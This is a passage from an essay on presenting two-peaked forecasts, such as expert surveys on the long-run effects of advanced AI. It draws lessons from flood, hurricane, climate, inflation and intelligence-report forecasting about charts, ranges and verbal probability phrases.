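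The public also never heard about a disagreement over how to estimate the crest. Forecasters convert a river's flow into a water level with a rating curve, which they draw from past measurements. Nobody had measured the river above its 1979 record, so they had to extend the curve by guesswork. The US Army Corps of Engineers had extended it differently, and its curve gave a better estimate of the crest. The difference between the two curves became known only after the flood. Forecasters of advanced AI always work beyond the range of past measurements, so they have a good reason to publish what rival methods predict before choosing one.

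The National Weather Service's *Actions Taken Following the Red River of the North Flood of 1997* (1998) reports that the agency had added explanations of uncertainty to its forecasts by August 1998. It later moved to probabilities. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported that in March 2009 the agency gave a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo. That forecast still gave only one river level, but people who read all of it were unlikely to mistake that level for a maximum.

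The users did not agree on a better format. When the survey team asked, some wanted one best estimate and others a full set of probabilities. Some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value, and some wanted a range only if it was narrow.

The same misreadings could easily recur with AI, because they came mainly from how people treat numbers. A minister who hears "5%" from both the 2022 and the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues may take the second as confirmation, although both surveys put much the same question to the same kind of people. The remedy is harder to copy, because the weather service could look up how often the river had exceeded its earlier figures, but there are no past transitions to advanced AI to count. Survey organisers can at least state whether a number is a median, a mean or a worst case, and what it assumes.

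### A cone around a single track

The National Hurricane Center has published a cone for each Atlantic storm since 2002. According to its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters choose one track for the storm's centre, with positions up to 120 hours ahead. Around each position they draw a circle just large enough to contain two-thirds of their forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out.

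The width therefore depends on past storms, not the current one. Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020) points out that it doesn't change from storm to storm or from one forecast to the next. Within a season, the cone is equally wide whether the computer models agree or disagree. Because every circle is centred on the one chosen track, the cone can never fork.

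*Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) examines how people read the hurricane forecast graphic in 2004, when four hurricanes struck the state. The cone then had a thin black line down the middle, which passed over Tampa Bay for more than a day before Hurricane Charley arrived. At 2 pm on 13 August the line jumped about 100 miles south. Less than two hours later Charley hit Punta Gorda with winds of 145 miles an hour. The director of the hurricane center called it "a very good forecast", because the area had been inside the cone for four days and under a hurricane warning for 24 hours.

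Many residents had looked at the line instead. A survey by several government agencies covered people living in zones at risk even from a weak hurricane. Around Tampa Bay, 53% of them evacuated, compared with 31% on the southwest coast, where Charley landed. Roughly half of those who stayed on the southwest coast said they would have left if the storm had seemed to be heading straight for them.

Broad and colleagues do not claim that the graphic caused people to stay. Evacuation orders, housing type, pets and access to transport also affect whether people leave, and people may explain their choices differently once they know where a storm went. But 57% to 68% of respondents in the areas studied called the graphic very important to their decision, and emergency managers also complained that people fixated on the line.

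Removing the line was neither popular nor clearly effective. The weather service asked for comments on three designs, and 540 of the 962 people who replied preferred the original. Only 121 chose the version that kept the dots but dropped the line between them, and one person complained of mentally joining the dots anyway. The respondents were volunteers interested in hurricane forecasts, so they were not typical of the public. The center took the line off its default map in 2009, yet a review published in 2017, after Hurricane Matthew, found that officials and the public were still focusing on it. Some evidence also favours the line. Eastern Research Group describes an experiment in which people who saw the line prepared more for a simulated hurricane than people who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the track.

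A median date for AI, such as 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, can mislead people in the same way as the line on a hurricane forecast map. An official who concludes from it that nothing need be ready before the 2040s is making the same mistake as the Punta Gorda residents who saw the line going to Tampa and thought they were safe.

The edges of a cone showing the long-run effects of AI would be less trustworthy than those of the hurricane cone. Hurricane forecasters issued 444 official forecasts for the Atlantic in 2012 alone and could compare each with what the storm did. The AI cone would have no such record, but it might look just as authoritative on a slide.

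### Texas or Florida

Charley stayed within the cone. Tropical Storm Debby is a better test of what happens when a forecast has two separate branches. It formed in the Gulf of Mexico on 23 June 2012, and the center's first bulletin, *Tropical Storm Debby Discussion Number 1* (2012), described the models as "split in two branches". Two models, including the main US global model, the GFS, showed the storm moving east across Florida. The rest showed it moving west towards Texas.

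The forecasters chose the western branch because most models predicted it, as did more than half of the runs in the GFS ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. That night, in *Tropical Storm Debby Discussion Number 2* (2012), they added that they expected a deeper storm than the weak, shallow one the GFS simulated, and that winds would steer a deeper storm west. Their first official track put Debby about 550 miles west of Tampa after three days. A cone drawn around such a track would leave out the Florida peninsula, the destination in the other branch.

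On the afternoon of 24 June, the center announced a "significant change" in *Tropical Storm Debby Discussion Number 6* (2012). The forecasters had earlier picked one peak, but the new track averaged the two groups of models and kept Debby wandering over the northeastern Gulf for three to four days. Debby drifted slowly at first but moved off to the east after the morning of 25 June, according to the conference paper *NCEP Global Ensemble System Forecasts for Tropical Storm Debby, 2012*, and Florida got the heavy rain.

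According to the Weather Prediction Center's *Tropical Storm Debby*, so many models were wrong together because they unrealistically linked the storm to another low-pressure system that they predicted over the western Gulf. Several models with the same flaw are not several independent pieces of evidence. Likewise, AI experts who all rely on one assumption, for instance that progress will continue at the pace of recent years, may look like a large majority while adding little to each other's case.

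Debby also shows that a good average record is little guide to how a divided forecast will turn out. The *2012 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Franklin, 2013) found that the center's average Atlantic track errors that year set records for accuracy at every lead time except five days. Better accuracy makes later cones narrower, and the center expected the Atlantic cone for 2026 to be 4–8% smaller than the one for 2025. A narrower cone is an improvement for most storms, but when a forecast has two branches, the cone is drawn more tightly around whichever branch the forecasters choose.

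*Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* describes a new version that the center also tested during the 2026 season. It replaces the circles with ellipses, to separate errors in speed from errors in direction, and covers 90% of past errors instead of two-thirds, so more storms will stay inside it. But the ellipses still follow a single track, so the shape can't fork either. Weather services in other countries have asked for a cone that widens when the models disagree, which would at least show readers that a storm like Debby is unusual.

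The center's public written discussions described both branches from the beginning and gave reasons for choosing one, but anyone who saw only the map missed this. That is a reason to put both branches of an AI forecast in the headline or the main chart. We can't tell from one storm whether Floridians would have prepared better if they had seen two cones. Experiments with other hurricane graphics test that more directly.

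The Debby forecasters also learned of their mistake within about a day. An AI panel that chose the wrong one of two branches for the 2040s might not find out for twenty years, while governments built policy on its choice. This makes the case for reporting both branches stronger for AI than it was for Debby, even though the evidence behind each branch is weaker.

### When wetter and drier average to nothing

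Planners of reservoirs and storm drains need to know how rainfall in their region will change. For some regions, some climate models project much more rain and others much less. The average change is then close to zero, so a map of averages shows the region in the same pale colour as one where every model projects little change. A planner could reasonably conclude that the region needs neither a reservoir nor bigger drains, when there is a serious chance that it will need one or the other.

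The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, dealt with this problem in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021. The report's more detailed marking scheme classifies each place on the map by whether at least 66% of the models project a change larger than natural variability would produce, and whether at least 80% of the models agree on the direction of the change.

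- If both answers are yes, the map has no marking, which signifies a robust change.
- If the changes are large enough but the models disagree on direction, crossed lines signify conflicting signals.
- If too few models project a large enough change, diagonal lines signify no change or no robust signal.

The threshold for "larger than natural variability" differs from model to model. Where scientists have a long simulation of the climate before industrialisation, they calculate it as

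γ = √2 × 1.645 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of 20-year averages in that simulation. It is multiplied by √2 because a projected change is the difference between two such averages, and by 1.645 because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean.

The table applies the scheme to four invented regions with ten models each, assuming a threshold of 5% for every model.

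| Region | Projected changes in rainfall | Average | Models above threshold | Models agreeing on direction | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five +20%, five −20% | 0% | 10 | 5 | Crossed lines |
| B | Five +1%, five −1% | 0% | 0 | 5 | Diagonal lines |
| C | Three +20%, three −20%, two +1%, two −1% | 0% | 6 | 5 | Diagonal lines |
| D | Eight +20%, two −20% | +12% | 10 | 8 | None |

The scheme marks regions A and B differently, even though they have the same average. The IPCC's previous report, from 2013, hatched places where the average change was small compared with natural variability, so it would have hatched both. The 2021 report also has a simpler scheme that marks only whether 80% of the models agree on the direction of change. That scheme gives A and B the same marking too.

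The detailed scheme also hides some projected changes. Region C gets the same lines as region B, although six of its ten models project a large change. Region D has no marking, although two models in ten project a severe drying, so a reader of the map would have no reason to prepare for it. Many experts consider an AI catastrophe unlikely but possible, and a rule that ignores any minority of up to 20% would discard the part of the forecast that worries them.

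Markings that show how far models agree may also do too little to correct the impression that an average creates. Daron, Lorenz, Taylor and Dessai (2021), in *Communicating future climate projections of precipitation change*, ran an online survey of people who produce or use climate projections. Respondents saw the same kind of rainfall data in different forms and gave the range of changes they expected. Those who saw the average of the models, or percentiles, gave significantly narrower ranges than those who saw the results of all the models. The average was especially misleading, even when it came with information on how far the models agreed on the direction of change. Respondents work with such data, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. Daron and colleagues recommend testing any graphic repeatedly on its intended readers before using it.

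An AI survey could borrow the distinction between "conflicting" and "no clear change" by separately counting the experts whose forecasts lean clearly towards good outcomes, those whose forecasts lean clearly towards bad ones, and those with no clear lean. Analysts would have to choose the cut-off for a clear lean themselves. Climate scientists can run a model for centuries of simulated time to see how much rainfall varies naturally, but analysts have no similar way to set a baseline for an expert's opinion of AI.

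The method would also detect only splits between experts. An expert who considers a very good and a very bad future equally likely has no lean, so analysts would group that expert with those who expect AI to change very little, which is the mistake the crossed lines prevent. To avoid it, analysts need to separately count the experts who give substantial probability to both extremes.

### What readers put inside a range

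Giving a range may not prevent misreadings like these, because a range has only two numbers and readers have to imagine how the probability is distributed between them.

*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how people without special training interpret numerical ranges. Participants imagined very different distributions behind the same numbers. Adding a best estimate made more of them picture something like a bell curve, with the middle values most likely. People who were good with numbers were also more likely to picture one. It made little difference whether the range described an outcome or a probability. Simple graphics reduced the variation between readers.

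A single range hides the gap between two peaks, whether readers picture a flat distribution or a bell curve. Suppose an economist gives a 50% chance to yearly growth of 1% to 3% and a 50% chance to growth of 12% to 18%, depending on whether AI automates research, and a report summarises this as "1% to 18%". The economist gives no chance to growth between 3% and 12%. A reader who considers every value in the range equally likely will put that chance at 53%, and a reader who pictures a bell curve with 95% of its probability inside the range will put it at 65%.

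Adding a best estimate makes this worse. The economist's average is 8.5%, and "8.5%, with a range of 1% to 18%" encourages readers to expect most of the probability to be around 8.5%, where there is none. If Dieckmann and colleagues' results hold for such forecasts, readers who are good with numbers, including many finance ministry staff, will be the most likely to make this mistake, because they tend to assume a bell curve.

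People can also mistake two scenario values for a range. In Grand Forks, many people took 47.5 and 49 feet as a minimum and a maximum. The same could happen with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the risk of an AI catastrophe, which are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A journalist who shortens them to "2% to 10%" leaves out the reason for the difference and implies limits that the experts never set.

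These findings about ranges should apply to AI better than the lessons from flood and storm forecasts, because they concern how people read numbers and don't depend on feedback or physical models. But the studies tested members of the public on ordinary ranges. No one has shown how often officials would assume the middle of a range is likely when the range comes from a two-peaked AI forecast.

Ranges also leave room for wishful reading. In a follow-up, *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), Dieckmann, Gregory, Peters and Hartman found that people's motives and worldviews influenced the distribution they imagined inside an ambiguous range. The effect shrank when the correct interpretation was clear. Someone who dislikes regulation could read "1% to 18%" as probably about 2%, and someone who expects an AI boom could read it as probably about 15%. "Either 1–3% or 12–18%, with equal chances and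 almost nothing in between" leaves both readers much less room for interpretation.

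## Which charts let readers see two peaks?

A chart can show at a glance that yearly economic growth is forecast to be either 1–3% or 12–18%, with equal chances and almost nothing in between, but several common charts can't show the gap. The table shows how this forecast would look in eight kinds of chart, assuming every value within each range is equally likely.

| Chart | What the reader sees | Two peaks visible? |
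|---|---|---|
| Bar with error lines | A bar up to the mean of 8.5%, with a line from 1.9% to 15.1% (one standard deviation each way) | No |
| Box plot | A box from 2% to 15% for the middle half of the probability, with lines out to 1% and 18% | No |
| Fan chart | A dark band from 1.6% to 16.2% (70% of the probability) inside a lighter one from 1.2% to 17.4% (90%) | No |
| Cumulative curve | A steep climb to 50%, a flat stretch from 3% to 12%, then a gentler climb to 100% | Yes, to a trained reader |
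| Histogram | Two columns of 25%, a gap, then six columns of about 8% | Yes |
| Quantile dotplot | Ten dots between 1% and 3%, and ten between 12% and 18% | Yes |
| Ensemble lines | Twenty simulated paths, about ten ending at 1–3% and ten at 12–18% | Yes |
| One dot per expert | A single dot, because one economist made the forecast | Only if experts form two camps |

Error bars, box plots and ordinary fan charts extend outward from a middle value to chosen limits, so they cover the gap between two peaks. Analysts could instead draw a fan chart's bands as highest-density regions, which can split in two around the gap.

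A histogram shows the gap but can mislead readers about how likely each peak is. Here the peak for fast growth is only a third as high as the other, because the same probability is spread over six columns instead of two. A reader who compares heights may conclude that fast growth is much less likely. Wide columns can also hide the gap. If each column covers ten percentage points, the chart has two equal columns side by side, at 0–10% and 10–20%.

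A quantile dotplot lets readers count dots instead of comparing heights. Padilla, Powell and colleagues explain in *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (2021) that every dot stands for the same share of the probability. If each dot stands for 5%, ten dots above 12% growth mean a 50% chance of growth above 12%. In the earlier experiments they review, quantile dotplots helped people remember a distribution and give more consistent probabilities than density curves did. The dotplots also worked better than intervals or text for decisions involving risk. Their example, a forecast of overnight temperatures, has one peak, but counting should work equally well with two.

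A chart with one dot per expert can look identical, but in that chart ten dots near 2% and ten near 15% would show two camps of experts. The caption therefore has to explain what each dot represents.

*Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987) compared nine displays of an uncertain quantity. Readers tended to confuse the peak of a distribution with its mean, and cumulative curves shown alone badly misled some people about the mean. Ibrekk and Morgan therefore recommended placing a cumulative curve directly above a density curve and marking the mean on both. This is good advice for a lopsided forecast with one peak, but in the growth forecast the mark would be in the middle of the gap between the two peaks.

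### An experiment with a two-peaked forecast

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested whether readers notice two peaks. They took temperature projections up to 2099 from 22 climate models and made three altered sets from them. One was evenly spread, one was bell-shaped and one had two clusters. Their analysis covered 440 people in the United States, each of whom saw one set in one of four charts:

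- all 22 lines
- nine representative lines
- a median line with a shaded 95% band
- a median line with a 95% band and a darker 50% band

Participants then chose the picture that best matched the shape of the forecasts, once for the whole period and once for 2099 alone.

For the whole period, people who saw 22 lines recognised the shape of each of the four sets more often than people who saw bands. People who saw the double band were more likely than those who saw lines to mistake the two-peaked set for a bell curve.

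For 2099 alone, the advantage of 22 lines over bands on the two-peaked set was small enough to be chance, which makes the main result less secure. The answer choices were pictures of bundles of lines in the whole-period question, which may have helped people who had just seen lines, and rows of dots in the 2099 question. The two clusters were also only moderately distinct. By 2099 their centres were 3.3 to 4 standard deviations apart, so the curve midway between them would be a quarter to half as high as the peaks. A forecast with a deeper dip between the peaks may be easier to recognise.

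In both questions, people who saw 22 lines recognised the two peaks more often than people who saw nine. In the question about 2099, nine lines did no better than bands. Earlier research on charts of COVID-19 forecasts recommended six to nine lines as a compromise between information and clutter. For a two-peaked forecast, that recommendation could leave only four or five lines in each cluster, which readers may not see as a group.

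Bands also made people much more likely to choose the lower of two points as a realistic upper limit. Readers seem to treat the edge of a band as the limit of what is possible, but a 95% band leaves out the most extreme 2.5% at each end. It could therefore entirely leave out a catastrophe that the forecast gives a 2% chance.

In a follow-up analysis of 796 people, Zou and colleagues varied the thickness or opacity of the nine lines, making those with many close neighbours thicker or darker and isolated ones thinner or fainter. The largest difference in thickness raised recognition of the two-peaked set by 13 percentage points, but this was the only clear improvement in 60 comparisons and may well be due to chance.

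Faintness had a clearer effect. At one setting, fading the isolated lines in the two-peaked set reduced the share of people who chose the higher upper limit by 23 percentage points. Only 2% of participants reported being unable to see the faintest lines, so most people apparently saw them and gave them less weight. Fading is useful if the faded forecasts are less credible. But fading AI forecasts just because few experts share them would make a minority warning look weak, regardless of the evidence for it.

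### The case for fan charts

A Bank of England working paper supports a chart that hides two peaks. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed invented inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person saw five of six chart types. One was a "speedometer", a dial with the probability of each inflation range written on it.

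Nearly all the charts conveyed the most likely value about equally well. They differed in how well readers could work out the chance that inflation would fall within a given range. Members of the public answered an estimated 50% of these questions correctly with fan charts, 42% with speedometers or box plots, and 17% with simple ranges. With equal weight on the central forecast and the uncertainty, speedometers scored slightly higher overall than fan charts, 0.73 against 0.71. But people rated speedometers 3.3 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.1 for fan charts, and the gap was wider among experts, at 3.4 against 5.8.

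In an experiment with 1,600 people, McMahon and colleagues also studied what happens after a forecast turns out to be wrong. At first, people who saw a single line had expectations slightly closer to the central bank's forecast than people who saw a fan chart. After a large error, both groups' expectations moved away from the forecast, but those of the fan chart group moved less. People who saw fan charts also learned more realistic ideas of how uncertain inflation is. These are strong reasons to keep fan charts, although Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping them in his 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting.

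These results do not carry over to a forecast with two peaks. All the fan charts showed single-peaked forecasts, and participants read in the caption that the central line marked the most likely outcomes. One question tested whether people understood that values near this line were more likely than values further away. An estimated 68% of the public answered correctly with a fan chart, compared with 54% with a single line. In the growth forecast above, the central line would run through the gap between the peaks, so that answer would be wrong, and a fan chart would encourage readers to give it.

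Fan charts still suit a one-peaked AI forecast, or the growth expected within a single scenario. An economist with two scenarios could draw a fan for each and print the scenario's weight beside it. McMahon and colleagues did not test scenarios, so it is unclear whether the advantages would hold.

Their findings also count against the popular practice of charting p(doom) with one dot per expert. One of their charts had nine dots for each period, each showing one forecaster's most likely value. Many people thought it showed little uncertainty, and more than three-quarters of the public read probabilities from it that it did not contain. Nearly all the experts recognised that they couldn't work out probabilities from it, but some of them also underestimated the uncertainty. The same could happen with panel A, in which ten experts each give a good outcome a 50% chance. Their dots would form a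 single stack, and readers could mistake the experts' agreement for confidence about the future.

### Several forecasts on one chart

When experts form two camps, a chart can show each camp's forecast separately, but readers then have to combine the forecasts themselves. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, studied how people do this in two experiments with 500 participants each. Participants saw two or four forecasts at once, as medians, intervals, density curves or animations. The forecasts agreed closely in some sets but not in others, and the sets with low agreement are the nearest to a two-peaked combined forecast.

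Many participants averaged the forecasts by eye, others picked one as the most likely outcome, and some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed. Officials who average two AI camps' forecasts this way will settle on a value between the peaks, and those who pick one forecast will overlook the other peak. Stating on the chart that the middle is unlikely might prevent the first mistake, and printing the weight given to each peak might prevent the second.

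People often treat each line in a bundle of possible hurricane tracks as a definite prediction rather than one sample of what might happen. *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this mistake persisted even after people had learned how to read the chart. A resident whose town lies under a line may then feel in more danger than someone living between two lines, although another run of the same model could have put the line over the other person's town instead. Similarly, readers of a bundle of AI timelines may remember 2031 as a definite forecast when it was just where one random path ended.

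In experiments, people sometimes felt safer when a hurricane forecast showed a bundle of separate tracks instead of a cone. According to *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, by Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, a 2016 study by Ruginski and colleagues found that people who saw separate tracks expected less damage and saw less uncertainty than people who saw a cone. Wider cones made people expect more damage, as if more uncertainty about the track meant a stronger storm. In 2017 Padilla and colleagues found that people took the separate tracks as the limits of what could happen. These comparisons are evidence about forecasts with one peak, because a cone has one central track.

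Animated charts could help, because they would show one possible outcome after another, with growth jumping between about 2% and about 15% and never stopping at 8%. In several experiments, animated outcomes worked better for lay readers than error bars or density plots. But Witt and Clegg found in 2022 that people were less likely to evacuate after seeing animated hurricane tracks. Animated charts also can't be used in printed briefings.

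Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect on caution. They showed 309 people ten separate COVID-19 forecasts, a combined forecast made from the medians of those ten, or both. The ten forecasts had similar lower limits, but a few had very high upper limits, so the set had a long upper tail rather than two peaks. People who saw only the separate forecasts gave 95% ranges that averaged about 414 cases wide, compared with 256 for people who saw only the combined forecast. Those who saw only the separate forecasts were also less likely to advise friends to send an unvaccinated child back to school (37.5% versus 49%).

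The high forecasts probably explain the difference. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme answers, found no significant difference in the widths, so a minority of readers with very wide ranges may have produced much of the difference. This explanation also helps reconcile the result with the hurricane experiments, because separate forecasts can make readers more cautious when a few stand out as alarming, but less cautious when the lines look like a complete list of what might happen.

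In a later experiment with 316 people, Yang and colleagues changed only the order of the ten forecasts on the chart. People gave an average range of 839 when the forecasts were sorted by the width of their ranges, and 657 when the order was random. The differences disappeared once people had also seen the combined forecast. In the original experiment, people's estimates also became similar after they had seen both displays, although those who saw the separate forecasts first still gave more cautious advice. An AI report should therefore put the combined and separate forecasts on the same page, so that readers can see both without clicking.

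The order in which forecasts appear matters most when readers stop early. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 people to decide whether to shut off a power line before high winds could start a fire. For each decision, participants saw one wind forecast and could ask for more, up to 20 in total. The forecasts formed a bell curve with one peak. When extra forecasts were free, people typically looked at five or six, and the order had no effect on their decisions.

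When each extra forecast cost one cent, many people decided after the first. Those who saw the lowest forecast first shut off the power less often than those who saw the highest first. Only 19 of the 144 participants whose forecasts came in a fixed order described that order correctly. The effect could be worse with a two-peaked forecast, because the first forecast would come from one peak and give no hint of the other. A minister with two minutes for a briefing on AI may also decide after the first forecast, so the first chart should show both peaks.

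Changing the format of a forecast may not help readers make better decisions. In *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts*, Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020) gave 79 experts and 59 non-experts forecasts of ice thickness as text, ten lines, a fan or a box plot. Participants had to choose between a cheap ship that could break through one metre of ice and a more expensive one that could break through five. The format affected how much uncertainty they saw but made no significant difference to how often they chose the right ship. The experiment varied the chance of thick ice, not the number of peaks.

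The scoring may have hidden some differences. Mulder and colleagues counted the large ship as the right choice only if the chance of thick ice was above 56%. With the costs they gave, the break-even point is 50%. The small ship cost £1,000, plus £8,000 if the ice was too thick, and the large one cost £5,000:

1,000 + 8,000 × p = 5,000, so p = 50%

In each format, one of the three forecasts gave exactly a 50% chance. That made both ships equally good choices, so choosing between them couldn't show who had understood the chart.

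Someone also has to choose which forecasts go on the chart. In their 2024 experiments, with 711 and 400 people, Zou and colleagues compared ways of choosing them, using real COVID-19 forecasts. The most effective method sorted the forecasts into groups of similar values and picked one at random from each group. People who saw the resulting chart made the best predictions and were among the least surprised by what happened, though no chart was best on every measure. The experiments did not compare single-peaked sets of forecasts with two-peaked ones.

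This method preserves the range of a two-peaked forecast but not the size of its peaks. Suppose 18 AI experts expect steady growth and two expect an explosion. If each camp forms one group, the chart will show one line per camp, and the camps will look equally large. Printing "18 experts" and "2 experts" beside the lines would correct that.

### One bar for each respondent

A chart by Grace and colleagues shows how each of 800 randomly selected respondents divided 100% probability among the survey's five long-run outcomes, so it almost entirely avoids choosing or combining forecasts. Each respondent has a thin vertical bar, with a coloured segment for each outcome from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The bars are ordered from the most optimistic respondent to the most pessimistic, using a weighted sum of their probabilities.

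The chart shows each person's whole outcome distribution, so readers can distinguish cases that look the same when averaged. Panel A would be ten identical bars, each half "good" and half "bad". Panel B would be five bars entirely in one colour and five entirely in the other.

The chart also shows the averages. Since all the bars have the same height and width, each colour's share of the total area equals the mean probability of that outcome. In the full survey the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, so that colour should fill about 9% of the chart. The two extremes are the easiest outcomes to compare across people, because one always starts at the bottom of the bar and the other at the top, while the three in the middle start at a different height in each bar.

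A lay reader may still miss the respondents with two-peaked forecasts, because the sorting places them among people with very different views. Suppose the weights are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. Someone who gives 50% to each extreme scores 0, and so does someone who gives 100% to "neutral". Their bars will be side by side in the middle of the chart, where most readers would expect to find moderates. Only a minority of the 800 bars can show strongly two-peaked forecasts, and on a slide 1,200 pixels wide, each bar is 1.5 pixels across, too narrow for anyone to pick out.

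Readers may also mistake the horizontal axis for time, since most charts that change from left to right show a trend over time. They would then see a future that starts well and steadily gets worse. A label such as "each bar is one researcher, most hopeful on the left" would help.

For a briefing, an analyst could show about 50 of the bars, chosen at random, and sort them by the smaller of each person's two extreme probabilities. Someone with 45% on each extreme would score 45, while committed optimists, committed pessimists and people who expect little change would all score close to 0. This would group the two-peaked forecasts at one end of the chart, where readers could count them.

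## Can "likely" and "unlikely" describe a forecast with two peaks?

Officials often receive a forecast as a sentence, without a chart. Some organisations therefore use a verbal probability scale, a list of phrases that each stand for a range of percentages. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for UN climate assessments. US intelligence analysts must follow the one in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

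| IPCC phrase | Probability | US intelligence phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

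The IPCC ranges overlap, so an event with a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The US ranges meet only at their ends. The two scales also define "unlikely" differently. A US analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not".

The IPCC and ODNI both keep confidence separate from likelihood. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree. Confidence differs from probability, since someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

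### A phrase describes one event

A word like "likely" describes the probability of one event, but the shape of a forecast depends on the relative probabilities of many outcomes. Suppose two experts each divide 100% among the five long-run outcomes in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

| | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with two peaks | 29 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 29 |
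| Expert with one peak | 15 | 22 | 26 | 22 | 15 |

On the IPCC scale, all ten of these probabilities are "unlikely". A report that used this scale would describe the two experts' forecasts identically, and it would call every possible future unlikely although one of them has to happen. The US scale does better, because 29% is "unlikely" and 15% is "very unlikely". But it needs five phrases, and few readers would work out a forecast's shape from them.

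"About as likely as not" is ambiguous even when there are only two outcomes. It fits panel A, whose experts all answer 50%, and panel B, whose two halves are certain of opposite outcomes. It would also fit ten experts who answer 50% because they have no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use the phrase for a lack of knowledge, and to describe the evidence and the agreement instead, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement". Readers would learn from that description that panel B is divided, but not that half of it is certain of disaster.

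The same guidance covers quantities that could be positive or negative because nobody understands the underlying processes well. Authors should describe the conditions or the evidence for each direction. If they know enough to give a full probability distribution or a range of percentages, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that to a phrase. So the IPCC's rules don't rely on one phrase for a forecast that could go in either direction.

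### Readers move phrases towards 50%

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how people understand the IPCC's probability words. They had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the panel meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

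Among volunteers who got no explanation of the phrases, an average of about 6% gave ranges within the IPCC's own for "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Letting another group open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button raised the figure only to 13.5%. When best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, they were always too close to 50%. Even with the table available, 52% of people gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%.

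Two further groups saw a numerical range next to each phrase, which worked better than a separate table. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported the same pull towards 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries. Printing the numbers beside the words again brought readers closer to what the IPCC meant. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to adopt this format and to narrow the range where the data allow, for example to "likely (65–75%)".

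In an AI forecast, this error would make a small second peak look larger. Suppose an expert gives a good outcome a 92% chance and a catastrophe 5%. In IPCC terms, the good outcome is "very likely" and the catastrophe "very unlikely". A reader who takes those phrases to mean 75% and 20% will think the expert is far more worried than they are.

Readers also interpret the same wording differently. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. Lehner and colleagues asked readers with years of experience in intelligence or policy to estimate the probabilities behind published political forecasts. A 2007 US intelligence estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers took this to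 mean a 70%, a 50% and a 30% chance that Turkey would succeed by mid-2009. Three ministers could leave the same briefing on AI with views this far apart without knowing it.

### "Unlikely" as off the scale

In their experiments, Budescu and colleagues asked people how probable an event was. People respond differently if they have to name an outcome that fits a phrase such as "unlikely". Suppose lava from a volcano has always stopped between 1 and 5 kilometres from the crater, most often at about 3. Asked to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the lava will reach … kilometres", many people will choose 5 or even 6, although 4 may also be unlikely enough to fit.

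Teigen, Juanchich and Riege described this extremity effect in 2013. Jenkins, Harris and Lark found it again in 2018 for volcanoes and other hazards, even when a number followed the word, as in "unlikely (20%)". So adding a number can improve people's estimate of a probability without correcting which outcome they imagine. Someone may read "very unlikely" as a 15% chance and still imagine an outcome that has never happened.

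A two-peaked forecast makes this worse because its least likely values can be in the middle. For the economist who expects yearly growth of either 1–3% or 12–18%, with nothing in between, growth of about 7% is unlikely, but a reader who connects "unlikely" with extremes will think of 20%. And if a report calls growth of 12–18% "unlikely" because it has a 30% chance, the same reader may think it is outside the forecast range.

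### A fair chance of success

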